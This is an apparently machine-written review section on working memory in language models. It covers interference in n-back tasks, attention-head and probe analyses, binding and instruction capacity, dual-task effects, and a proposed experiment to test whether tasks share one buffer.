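Comparisons between individual models fit the single-resource view less well. Llama 4 Maverick was far better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on first values and far worse on latest values. If one resource determined both scores, the model with more of it should have done better on both. The seven Claude models, whose estimated sizes range from 10 to 300 billion parameters, had the seven highest scores on latest values. Something these models share, perhaps their training, seems to matter more than size for ignoring outdated values.

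## Whether models fail to find an item or fail to use it

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer on an interference test whether the model looked up the wrong item or looked up the right one and misused it. To separate these failures, they have to look inside the model while it makes mistakes. Two 2026 studies did this with n-back. Both attribute the errors to interference from the other letters, although their evidence is stronger at some points than at others.

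### Several letters in one vector

Xiong and colleagues gave working-memory tasks to a diverse set of pretrained language models. The models did worse as load increased, and both recent items and regularities in the material biased their answers.

Xiong and colleagues found that pretrained models hold several items in overlapping representations, so they have to suppress the unwanted items before they can answer correctly. Small transformers trained only on n-back can instead learn to copy the one letter they need and ignore the rest.

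In the 2-back sequence b, s, h, b, for example, the vector at the last position might contain traces of all three earlier letters, with the strongest from h, the most recent. The relative strengths are invented for illustration.

| Earlier letter | Places back | Strength of trace | Strength after halving the other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| s (target) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b (lure) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

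If the model judges a match by how strongly the current letter already appears in this mixture, the strength is 0.6 for the lure and would be 0.8 for a true match two back. Halving the traces of the other letters widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. The mixture resembles the superimposed items in Oberauer's theory of human memory.

The example also suggests why a higher n could be harder even with the same number of letters in the context. At 1-back the target is the most recent letter and has the strongest trace, whereas at 4-back three letters are more recent.

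To test whether the overlap causes errors, Xiong and colleagues suppressed the models' internal information about the items' content, and performance improved. They also found that models with better working-memory scores did better on standard benchmarks, but general ability could explain that correlation.

Gong points out that attention averaged over many trials cannot show whether interference or imprecise attention causes the errors. The average could peak at the target even if attention went elsewhere on the trials where the model made mistakes. He therefore examined the error trials separately.

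### Which letters the models wrongly accept

Gong tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and four Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At each letter, he measured how much higher the model's log probability was for "match" than for "no match". He used 200 sequences to choose the threshold above which this difference counted as a "match" answer, then applied it to 1,000 others, so a general bias against answering "match" is unlikely to cause a low score.

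| Model | d′ at 1-back | d′ at 3-back | d′ at 6-back | Nearest lures accepted at 2-back | Other non-matches accepted at 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1.25 | 1.40 | −0.06 | 83% | 12% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.19 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 64% | 3% |
| GPT-2 124M | 2.15 | 1.28 | −0.02 | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 2.34 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.58 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 81% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.28 | 1.60 | 1.15 | 63% | 1% |
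| Median of all 15 | 2.57 | 1.40 | 0.52 | 79% | 4% |

Larger models did much better at 1-back, but their advantage shrank as n rose. Even the largest model accepted 63% of lures one place from the target as matches, but only 1% of other non-matches. It evidently detected whether a letter had appeared recently, but was poor at using how far back it had appeared.

### The heads that carry the task

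To find the important attention heads, Gong ran each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, and therefore in the correct answer. He then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. If this moves the model's answer most of the way towards its answer in the first run, the head carries information that the answer depends on. At 2-back, the most important head alone recovered 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

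As a check, he replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages, which removes everything that varies from trial to trial. The median change in d′ was −0.93. Doing the same to ten random heads in the same layers had no effect on the median.

Larger models lost less. Qwen2.5-14B's d′ dropped by only 0.21, while the smallest Pythia models lost about 1.6. The largest model therefore apparently spreads the task over many more heads, so measuring only its few most important heads may miss much of what it does.

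### Attention on missed matches

For the five most important heads, Gong added up the attention from the current letter to each earlier line of the prompt. Each line held a letter, its answer and a line break. He counted the target as located if its line received at least as much attention as each adjacent line.

If imprecise attention caused missed matches, the heads should often fail this test on the misses. They failed it on a median of only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. The medians exclude GPT-2 Large, whose most important heads attended to none of the three lines.

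He then trained a simple classifier on correctly answered trials to predict the answer from the heads' outputs, and applied it to the misses. On 41% to 57% of misses, depending on n, the heads attended to the target but their outputs already pointed to "no match". On another 27% to 43%, the outputs correctly pointed to "match", but later layers lost this information.

The test for locating the target is lenient. A target line with 12% of the attention passes if the lines on either side have 10% each. Heads can also pass without identifying which letter is n back. On a match trial, the target is the same letter as the current one, so a head that attends to earlier copies of the current letter will attend to the target.

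The heads seem to search in this way. On non-matches that the models answered correctly, the heads found the letter n back only about 25% of the time, less than the 33% expected if all three lines were equally likely. The heads therefore find repeated letters much more reliably than they find the letter n back.

The medians also hide large differences between models.

| Model | Misses at 2-back with attention off target | Misses at 3-back with attention off target |
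|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68% | 51% |

In the largest model, attention was off target on most misses. The five heads may be only a small part of the method this model uses, as the 0.21 loss suggests, or the model may fail to find the target more often than the smaller models do. Either way, the evidence that models find the target on misses comes mainly from the smaller ones.

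### Attention on lures

In 91% to 96% of the cases where a model wrongly accepted a lure, a line next to the target received more attention than the target. Gong argues that this follows from searching by letter, although it looks like what the precision account predicts.

In the sequence b, s, h, b, an attention head that searches for b will find the lure, which is the first b, so in that sense the search succeeds. The model can still answer correctly if it also uses the fact that this b was three back, not two. It makes a mistake when it ignores the distance and treats the repeat as a match.

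A person might make a similar mistake when checking whether a guest visited on Tuesday. They find the guest's name under Monday in the visitors' book and answer yes, without using the date on the page.

This explanation requires the model to have information about how far back the letter appeared. If its internal vectors do not encode whether the letter was two or three positions back, the model has failed to retrieve something it needs, and the precision account could still be right.

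### Distance information that the answer ignores

Gong looked for this information by training linear probes on the residual stream at the current letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal activations. These probes had to distinguish true matches from lures. The current letter appears earlier in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting a repeat.

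He scored the probe and the model by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Measure | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC of the models' own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Median AUC of the probe at the best depth | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Wrongly accepted lures that the probe recognised as lures, median | 95% | 86% |
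| The same for Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 95% |

The probe did no better than chance at the input to the first layer, because the vector there contains only the current letter. The layers must therefore compute the distance information. It was easiest to read in the middle layers and became harder to read towards the output. Xiong and colleagues had also found this pattern for relative position.

The results were weaker for GPT-2. At 3-back, the probe's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the four GPT-2 models, and the probe correctly classified only 53% to 69% of the lures that the models wrongly accepted. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from missing or unclear information.

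For the other models, the probe makes it unlikely that lure errors occur because the model has lost track of where the letter was. It doesn't explain why the answer ignores the distance, but a residual stream can contain many facts that the model doesn't use for the task. The probe learned to separate matches from lures using many labelled examples, whereas the model had an instruction and three solved sequences.

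### Sharper attention and blurred letters

Gong therefore changed the models' activity to see what improved their answers. He tested all 15 models at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back, leaving out two of the 45 combinations because the unmodified model scored close to chance. He chose a new answer threshold after each change.

One change further concentrated the attention of the three most important heads on the positions they already attended to most. This should help if the heads found the target but took in too much from its neighbours.

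Another change blurred the identity of every earlier letter except the target. He calculated the average vector for each of the 20 letters and subtracted the overall average. These 20 differences add up to zero, so they span 19 dimensions. He then halved each non-target letter's component in those dimensions, at every layer. The model still had the letters' positions but less information about which letters they were.

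| Change | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (2-back and 3-back only) | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the other letters' identity | +0.46 |
| Remove a random 19-dimensional part instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead (2-back and 3-back only) | −1.54 |

Blurring the other letters raised d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations. At 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. The benefit tended to be larger in larger models (rank correlation of 0.57). In Qwen2.5-14B, d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its 2.42 at 2-back without blurring.

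Sharpening had little effect. Gong also changed the sharpness of every head at once, and slightly flatter attention gave the best score in 19 of 30 cases, while sharper attention did so in only two. The models' attention is therefore not too diffuse in general.

The random removal shows that deleting 19 arbitrary dimensions is not enough to produce the gain. But the models' vectors have at least 512 dimensions, so 19 random dimensions contain on average less than 4% of the letter information, measured by squared length. They may also contain much less of the vector's overall activity than the letter dimensions do. A stricter control would remove dimensions that are as active as the letter dimensions but unrelated to letters.

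Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers. The median gain was 0.11, about a fifth of the gain from his own method. The smaller figure may be a better guide to what a model could gain in practice, because this intervention does not seem to reveal which letter is the target, whereas his own method does by blurring every letter but one. Xiong and colleagues found the largest gains in the weakest models, while Gong's increased with model size.

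### A formula for the readout

Gong uses a simple formula to explain why blurring helps more than sharpening. It describes the readout, which is the step from information present inside the model to its answer:

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

Here S is the gap that the true signal creates between the average evidence on match trials and on non-match trials. β is the effect of the other letters on this gap, and it is usually negative because lures make non-matches look more like matches. The spread has two parts, σ_D from the other letters and σ_z from everything else.

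Removing a fraction α of the other letters' content shrinks both of their effects:

d′(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

Suppose S is 3, β is −1, and both parts of the spread are 1.

| Fraction removed (α) | Gap | Spread | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Many attention heads in many layers can add traces of other letters to the current position. If one head contributes 5% of these traces, sharpening its attention until it adds none would raise d′ by only about 0.07. Blurring the letters themselves reduces the traces from every head, and removing half of these traces this way raises d′ by about 0.82.

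The formula does not fit all of Gong's results. With a negative β, it predicts that removing all of the other letters' content works best, but removing half worked better. Complete removal may push the vectors outside the range that later layers can handle. Gong did not derive the formula from the models' trained weights, and with four adjustable quantities it could fit many results.

It also has no term for n, so it can explain why scores fall with load only if the signal gets weaker or the other letters interfere more as n rises.

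### The fall with load after blurring

If interference from the other letters causes the fall in scores, reducing it should flatten the curve. Adding each model's gain in Gong's results to its original score gives these medians for the 15 models:

| | 2-back | 3-back | 4-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Half of the other letters' identity removed | 2.65 | 1.99 | 1.29 |

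The whole curve rises, but median d′ still falls by about half from 2-back to 4-back in both rows. The remaining half of the letters' identity could still cause some of this fall, and removing it completely might give a different result. But if interference were the main cause, halving it should have noticeably reduced the decline.

Interference therefore explains many of the errors at a given n better than it explains why errors increase with n. The signal may also weaken with distance, perhaps because models get little practice from ordinary text at comparing items exactly four places apart.

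### Why the gains are ambiguous

A lure causes false alarms only because it repeats the current letter, so blurring that letter makes the lure much less effective. At 2-back, the models rarely accepted other non-matches even without the blurring, so most of the drop in false alarms there must come from lures.

The precision account predicts the same improvement. If the model attends to a lure and retrieves its letter, blurring that letter weakens the false evidence. Blurring may also redirect attention, because Gong changed the vectors from which later layers compute their keys. A head that attends to positions containing b is less likely to select one that no longer clearly contains b.

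When a model misses a match, the target usually has more attention than its neighbours, so sharpening increases its lead. If the target's score is 1 higher than a neighbour's, it receives 2.7 times as much attention, and sharpening raises this to about 4.5 times. Since sharpening hardly helped, a slight spread of attention to neighbouring letters is probably not the main cause of misses.

When a lure scores higher than the target, sharpening attention increases the lure's advantage. If its score is 2 higher, the lure receives about 7 times as much attention as the target before sharpening and about 20 times as much afterwards. The result therefore counts against the idea that attention is too diffuse, an explanation close to the one Gong and Zhang proposed for small transformers, but it does not rule out that the heads respond too strongly to the letter and too weakly to its distance.

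Alternatively, the models may follow a loose rule, such as "say match if this letter appeared recently". Gong's check for the drift that *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* describes could miss this, because a model could encode the distance, which a probe would detect, but ignore it when answering. Blurring would also help such a model, because the target would be the only recent letter it could read clearly.

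Qwen2.5-14B probably does not follow such a rule completely at 2-back, since its own preference separated matches from lures with an AUC of 0.81. The loose rule remains plausible for the median model, whose AUC was 0.63. The models have distance information but mostly fail to use it. We cannot tell from their errors alone whether other letters prevent them from using it or whether they never properly learned that distance matters.

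### Results that would count against interference

An experimenter could fix each head's attention weights at their original values and then blur only the content the heads retrieve. If the gain in d′ disappeared, blurring must have worked by redirecting attention, and the interference account would lose much of its support.

A second experiment could strengthen the heads' response to distance, or direct the most important heads to the target, without changing any letters. The interference account predicts a modest gain, since many other heads would still add traces of other letters. A gain as large as the one from blurring would instead suggest that the models' main problem is selecting the right position.

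If recent letters leave stronger traces, a lure one place more recent than the target should cause more errors than a lure one place further back. Gong's published rates combine the two, so they cannot be used to test this. If the further lures caused just as many errors, recency could not explain why a higher n is harder.

Giving models more solved examples would test whether lure errors come from a poor grasp of the rule. If the examples removed most of these errors while the model's internal representations of the letters still overlapped just as much, poor knowledge of the rule would explain the errors better than interference. When models get only an instruction, as in the tests by Liang and colleagues, the larger problem may be that they follow the 1-back rule instead of the one requested.

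Scores also fell with n when Gong sent one letter per chat message to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their d′ was 1.8 to 2.0 at 1-back and 0.4 to 0.7 at 6-back. But he ran the internal analyses only on letters, with the line-by-line prompts. In the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters, the most important heads mattered less than they did in the smaller models, and attention was off target on most misses. If a wider set of heads in larger models also missed the target, the claim that models find the item but fail to use it would apply only to small models.

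Gong is the sole author of the preprint, which appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. He earlier helped propose the precision account that he now argues against. Xiong and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, but the two studies' results differ on whether weak or strong models benefit more from suppressing letter information. Repeating both interventions on the same larger models would show whether this difference comes from the methods or the choice of models.

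## Whether different tasks draw on one shared buffer

A shared buffer would be an internal store of limited size that very different tasks use, so its effects should appear in more than one kind of test. Wang and Sun inferred such a resource from their interference experiments, but in all of these the model had to report the latest value of a key. Most of the evidence from inside language models also comes from one task, n-back, in which letters interfere with other letters.

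### What a shared buffer predicts

Suppose a model's buffer has 12 units, a letter takes up two and a colour one. The model can hold six letters, twelve colours, or a mixture such as three letters and six colours. A model with 24 units can hold twice as many of each. If tasks share a buffer like this, four things should be true. Most of them could also result from attention-based retrieval, in which the model fetches each item from the text when it needs it.

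| Prediction of a shared buffer | Could attention-based retrieval produce it too? |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated loads trade off, because each colour leaves less room for letters | Yes, if the second task adds text or changes what the model attends to |
| Limits agree across tasks | Yes, if the tasks rely on the same attention heads |
| Scores correlate across models, even after controlling for general ability | Yes, if some models are better at retrieval in general |
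| The number of items matters more than their similarity | Not easily, because similar items are harder for attention to tell apart |

A model's limits on two tasks can differ and still be consistent with one shared buffer. In the example, both models hold twice as many colours as letters, so the test is whether a model with a higher limit on one task has a proportionally higher limit on the other.

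More items also compete for attention in a longer list, so it would be better evidence for a buffer if performance fell when the model had to remember more unrelated items in a text of the same length.

### Sums in the middle of a sentence

In the operation span task, people solve sums between the letters they have to remember. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) adapted this to reading by placing the parts of a sum between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model then answered a yes-or-no question about who did what.

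Some sentences were plausible ("The bartender blended the cocktail") and others were not ("The cocktail blended the bartender"). People under mental load tend to go by what is plausible instead of what the sentence says. Emura and Sugawara therefore expected a second task to widen the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences. They compared three conditions:

- The model read the sentence without sums.
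- The model read the sentence with sums but had to ignore them.
- The model read the sentence with sums, solved them, then answered the question.

The last two conditions contain the same sentences and sums, so the jumbled input alone cannot explain a difference between them. In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums widened the gap more than ignoring them did, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered nearly every question correctly. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the sums lowered accuracy about equally whether the models solved or ignored them.

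Emura and Sugawara conclude that the second task used up resources that the three affected models needed for grammar. Their human participants showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 when they ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. However, only 14 of the 33 passed the screening, and Emura and Sugawara did not test the differences for significance.

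The results for the three models are consistent with a shared buffer, especially since numbers are not easily confused with words like "cocktail". But a model that has to solve the sums also has to attend to numbers it could otherwise ignore. It solves them before answering the question, so its solutions probably put more text between the sentence and the answer. Errors were most common with 30-digit numbers, which would be consistent with either a fuller buffer or a longer interruption.

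The study also does not show whether reading the sentence made the arithmetic worse, because Emura and Sugawara removed every trial with a wrong sum. The evidence for a shared buffer would be stronger if a model told to prioritise the sums got more of them right but understood fewer sentences.

Mittal (2026), as summarised in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), found that when models had to follow rules about the form of their answers while doing another task, each could interfere with the other. The added task lowered compliance with the rules by 2–21%, and a rule about form lowered one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

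That recovery is hard to explain if the buffer was full, because repeating a rule does not make more room. If the repeated rules had displaced something else from the buffer, performance on the other task should have fallen. On the retrieval account, repetition helps because it puts the rule close to where the model applies it.

### How many bindings a model can recall

If tasks share a buffer, its size as measured on one task should predict the limits on others. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many bindings a model can recall, where each binding links a name to an assigned task. The model read a list of bindings, sometimes followed by unrelated filler text, and then had to complete a line such as "The task for Anna is:".

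They define a model's capacity as the smallest number of bindings at which its recall falls below the midpoint between chance and its recall of a single binding. Guessing at random among all the possible tasks would be right 4% of the time, so for a model that recalls a single binding 96% of the time, the midpoint is 50%.

Of the 30 open models tested, one was excluded because it could barely recall a single binding. The other 29 had capacities from 3 to 24, the largest number of bindings tested.

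| Family | Model sizes | Capacity at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

Models trained with pre-2023 methods had a median capacity of 3, compared with 16 for those trained with newer methods. The Pythia figures are close to Cowan's estimate of about four chunks for people, but Qwen2.5 3B reached the top of the scale.

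Pythia 12B had a capacity of only 4, although it has about four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 3B. A limit of about four is therefore not a general property of transformers.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also fitted smooth curves to the recall of 12 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. On these curves, capacity was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77%. This estimate is based on 11 models from four families.

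The two methods can give very different figures for the same model. OPT 1.3B had a capacity of 10 in the first set of measurements and about 38 in the second. Because a model's measured limit can differ almost fourfold within one task, a similar or different limit on another task is weak evidence for or against a shared buffer. Adding bindings also lengthens the text, so neither method separates the effect of having more items from the effect of having more text to search.

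### What filler text does to recall

The filler results are more informative. With eight bindings, 256 tokens of filler lowered median recall from 54% to 20%. Filler also made models lose a median of about 14% of their recall of a single binding, and Pythia 410M lost more than half.

Whether filler reduced capacity depends on the baseline. Capacity fell by almost half when measured against recall of a single binding without filler, but the median model kept 96% of its capacity when the single-binding baseline included the same filler.

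In the median results, filler worsened recall of even one binding but had little further effect on how recall fell as bindings were added. This pattern fits better with filler making each lookup less reliable than with filler using up storage, although individual models varied. If filler took up half of a buffer that could hold 12 bindings, a model should still recall one binding easily but reach its limit at about six.

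Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that recall alone cannot distinguish storage from access. They write recall as

p = b + (1 − b)·s·a

where b is the chance of guessing correctly, s is the chance that the model has kept the binding, and a is the chance that it finds a binding it has kept. If b is 4% and recall is 52%, then s·a is 0.5. The model may have lost half of the bindings, or it may have kept them all and found only half.

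They also tested whether similarity between names explained the errors. In seven models, a binding's position in the list predicted errors with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the overlap between the names' internal vectors improved this by less than 0.005. That counts against a simple retrieval account in which models mix up names with similar vectors. It is only weak evidence for a buffer, because a buffer that fills in order and attention that depends on position could both make some positions harder to recall.

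Ravulapalli and Chadha treat working memory as a "useful family of tasks, rather than a single capacity". Their test requires only looking up fixed facts, whereas n-back also requires updating and comparison.

### A limit on instructions

Kutomanov measured a different limit by giving GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. Scoring each replacement as right or wrong gave 642,430 results. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

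If the limit were simply the number of rules a buffer could hold, it should not depend on how often the model applied them. The extra replacements might take up room in the buffer, but they also require more lookups. The study tested only one model on one task, so it cannot show whether the limit on rules is related to limits on other tasks.

These figures also cannot be compared directly with binding capacity, because Kutomanov required 95% accuracy, while Ravulapalli and Chadha used a midpoint that is usually near 50%. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that changing the criterion can even reverse the ranking of models whose recall falls at different rates.

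### Correlations between tests

If tasks draw on one shared buffer, models that do well on one memory test should do well on others. Hou and colleagues found little sign of this in CogBattery. Across their 54 models, digit span and n-back correlated at 0.08, compared with 0.32 in a sample of 345 people. Digit span correlated at 0.44 with the Stroop test, although naming a colour requires almost no memory.

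Models' scores on these tests were highly consistent, so unreliable measurement does not explain the low correlation between n-back and span. But 16 models gave the same answer on nearly every n-back trial, and a model that always gives the same answer has a d′ near zero however good its memory is. Failure to follow the task could therefore hide a shared limit. N-back and span are also only weakly related in people, so the low correlation alone does not rule out a shared buffer.

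Hou and colleagues also looked for shared abilities across all 13 tests. One component accounted for 39% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. A common memory store could contribute to this component, but so could anything else that improves with size.

They then sorted the tests into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and predicted the scores of model families they had left out. Adding a model's scores on other tests from the same group reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which was not statistically reliable. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well.

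In simulations where tests from the same group were related about as strongly as in people, the original groups nearly always beat at least 95% of random ones, so the method could probably have detected relationships that strong. But it tested all five groups together, so it could have missed a buffer shared only by the three memory tests.

### The J-space as a candidate

Correlations between task scores cannot identify a store inside a model. The best candidate so far for such a store is the J-space, which researchers at Anthropic describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change to the residual stream on the model's tendency to produce that word now or later. This gives each word a direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of vectors that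 combine a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share a small amount of information. Different computations in the model also use the same contents. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

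Removing the strongest J-space contents reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected the model's ability to find an answer in a passage. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The researchers did measure limits on the J-space, but the answer depends on what they counted.

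| What they counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Word directions active at one position in one layer | about 25 |
| Unrelated list words present at one position, across layers | about 6 |
| Unrelated list words present at one position in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Related list words present at one position, across layers | nearly all 80 |

The last figure includes words the model had not yet read. After the model read a few animal names, for instance, the J-space contained animal words in general, so the model was representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items. When the list changed to a new category, the old category's words disappeared from the J-space after the model had read a few more words.

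In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, compare these figures with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. They suggest that the count of 25 is too high because several words can describe one idea, and that giving the model two tasks at once would better test for a bottleneck.

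Anthropic researchers tested whether different tasks share one buffer by asking a model to copy a sentence while it thought about other things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same positions about as often as expected if they were independent. But when the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruits and the answer appeared together at only 9% of positions, compared with the 29% expected. The answer appeared prominently at some position in 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task.

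This is the most direct evidence of competition between unrelated loads inside a model. Yet a buffer limited only by the number of items should hold two concepts about as well as a concept and a number. The difference may come from the calculation, which must produce 9 before 7 and so needs several consecutive layers. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the results suggest limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

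A limit at one position differs from a limit on the whole model, because the model can spread its load over the vectors at several positions. In the copying test, the fruits appeared in one part of a word or sentence and the answer in another. Later positions can use attention to retrieve either one.

The limit of about six unrelated words also applies to what was present while the model read a list, not to what it could recall afterwards. Other models can repeat 50 digits without an error, so they evidently do not need to hold a whole list at one position to copy it.

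The J-space paper's capacity experiments did not include n-back or span tests, and neither did the 14 tasks used to measure the effect of removing J-space contents. Removing those contents during both tests would be a useful next step. If the J-space is the shared buffer, removal should lower scores more on 3-back than on 1-back, and more on long backward spans than on short ones. If n-back scores fell equally at every n, the J-space might help the model follow the instruction or compare letters, but not be the reason scores drop as n increases.

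### An experiment to separate the two hypotheses

A clearer test would combine two unrelated tasks and vary how many items the model must remember for one of them, while keeping the length of the text fixed. The prompt could begin with eight names, each paired with a colour, followed by 24 lines such as "k, Anna blue". For each line, the model would judge whether the letter matched the one three lines earlier and whether the name and colour matched the original pairing.

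The model would give both verdicts as a single token, for example 1 for "match, true" and 2 for "match, false", so it would have to make both judgements in one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Correct answers beside the earlier lines would keep it from switching to another rule.

The prompt would always contain all eight names, but the statements would use only two, four or eight of them, and the instruction would specify which. A second version would pair the names with letters instead of colours. These letters would come either from the same set as the n-back letters or from a different one.

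| Change | Shared buffer | Attention-based retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Statements use eight names instead of two | d′ on n-back falls | little change, because each line still needs one letter and one colour |
| Names go with letters from the n-back set instead of other letters | little change, because the number of items is the same | more false alarms on the shared letters |
| Instruction gives priority to the colours | colours improve and n-back gets worse | little exchange between the tasks |
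| Heads that find the n-back letter get their attention weights from the two-name version | most of the loss remains | most of any loss disappears |

The last change would need a model whose internal activity researchers can alter. It would show whether n-back scores dropped because the model failed to find the letter or because of something that happened after it found the letter.

The model might look up each name in the prompt only when a line mentioned it. It would then never hold more than one name at a time, and using eight names would be no harder than using two. A buffer that the model refills from the text on every line would be very hard to distinguish from attention-based retrieval.

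The result could also be mixed, with unrelated colours lowering n-back scores a little and shared letters lowering them a lot. That would suggest that contents from both tasks overlap in the same vectors and that the drop in scores depends on how much they overlap. The tasks would then share limited space, as in the buffer hypothesis, but the limit would come from interference rather than a fixed number of places.
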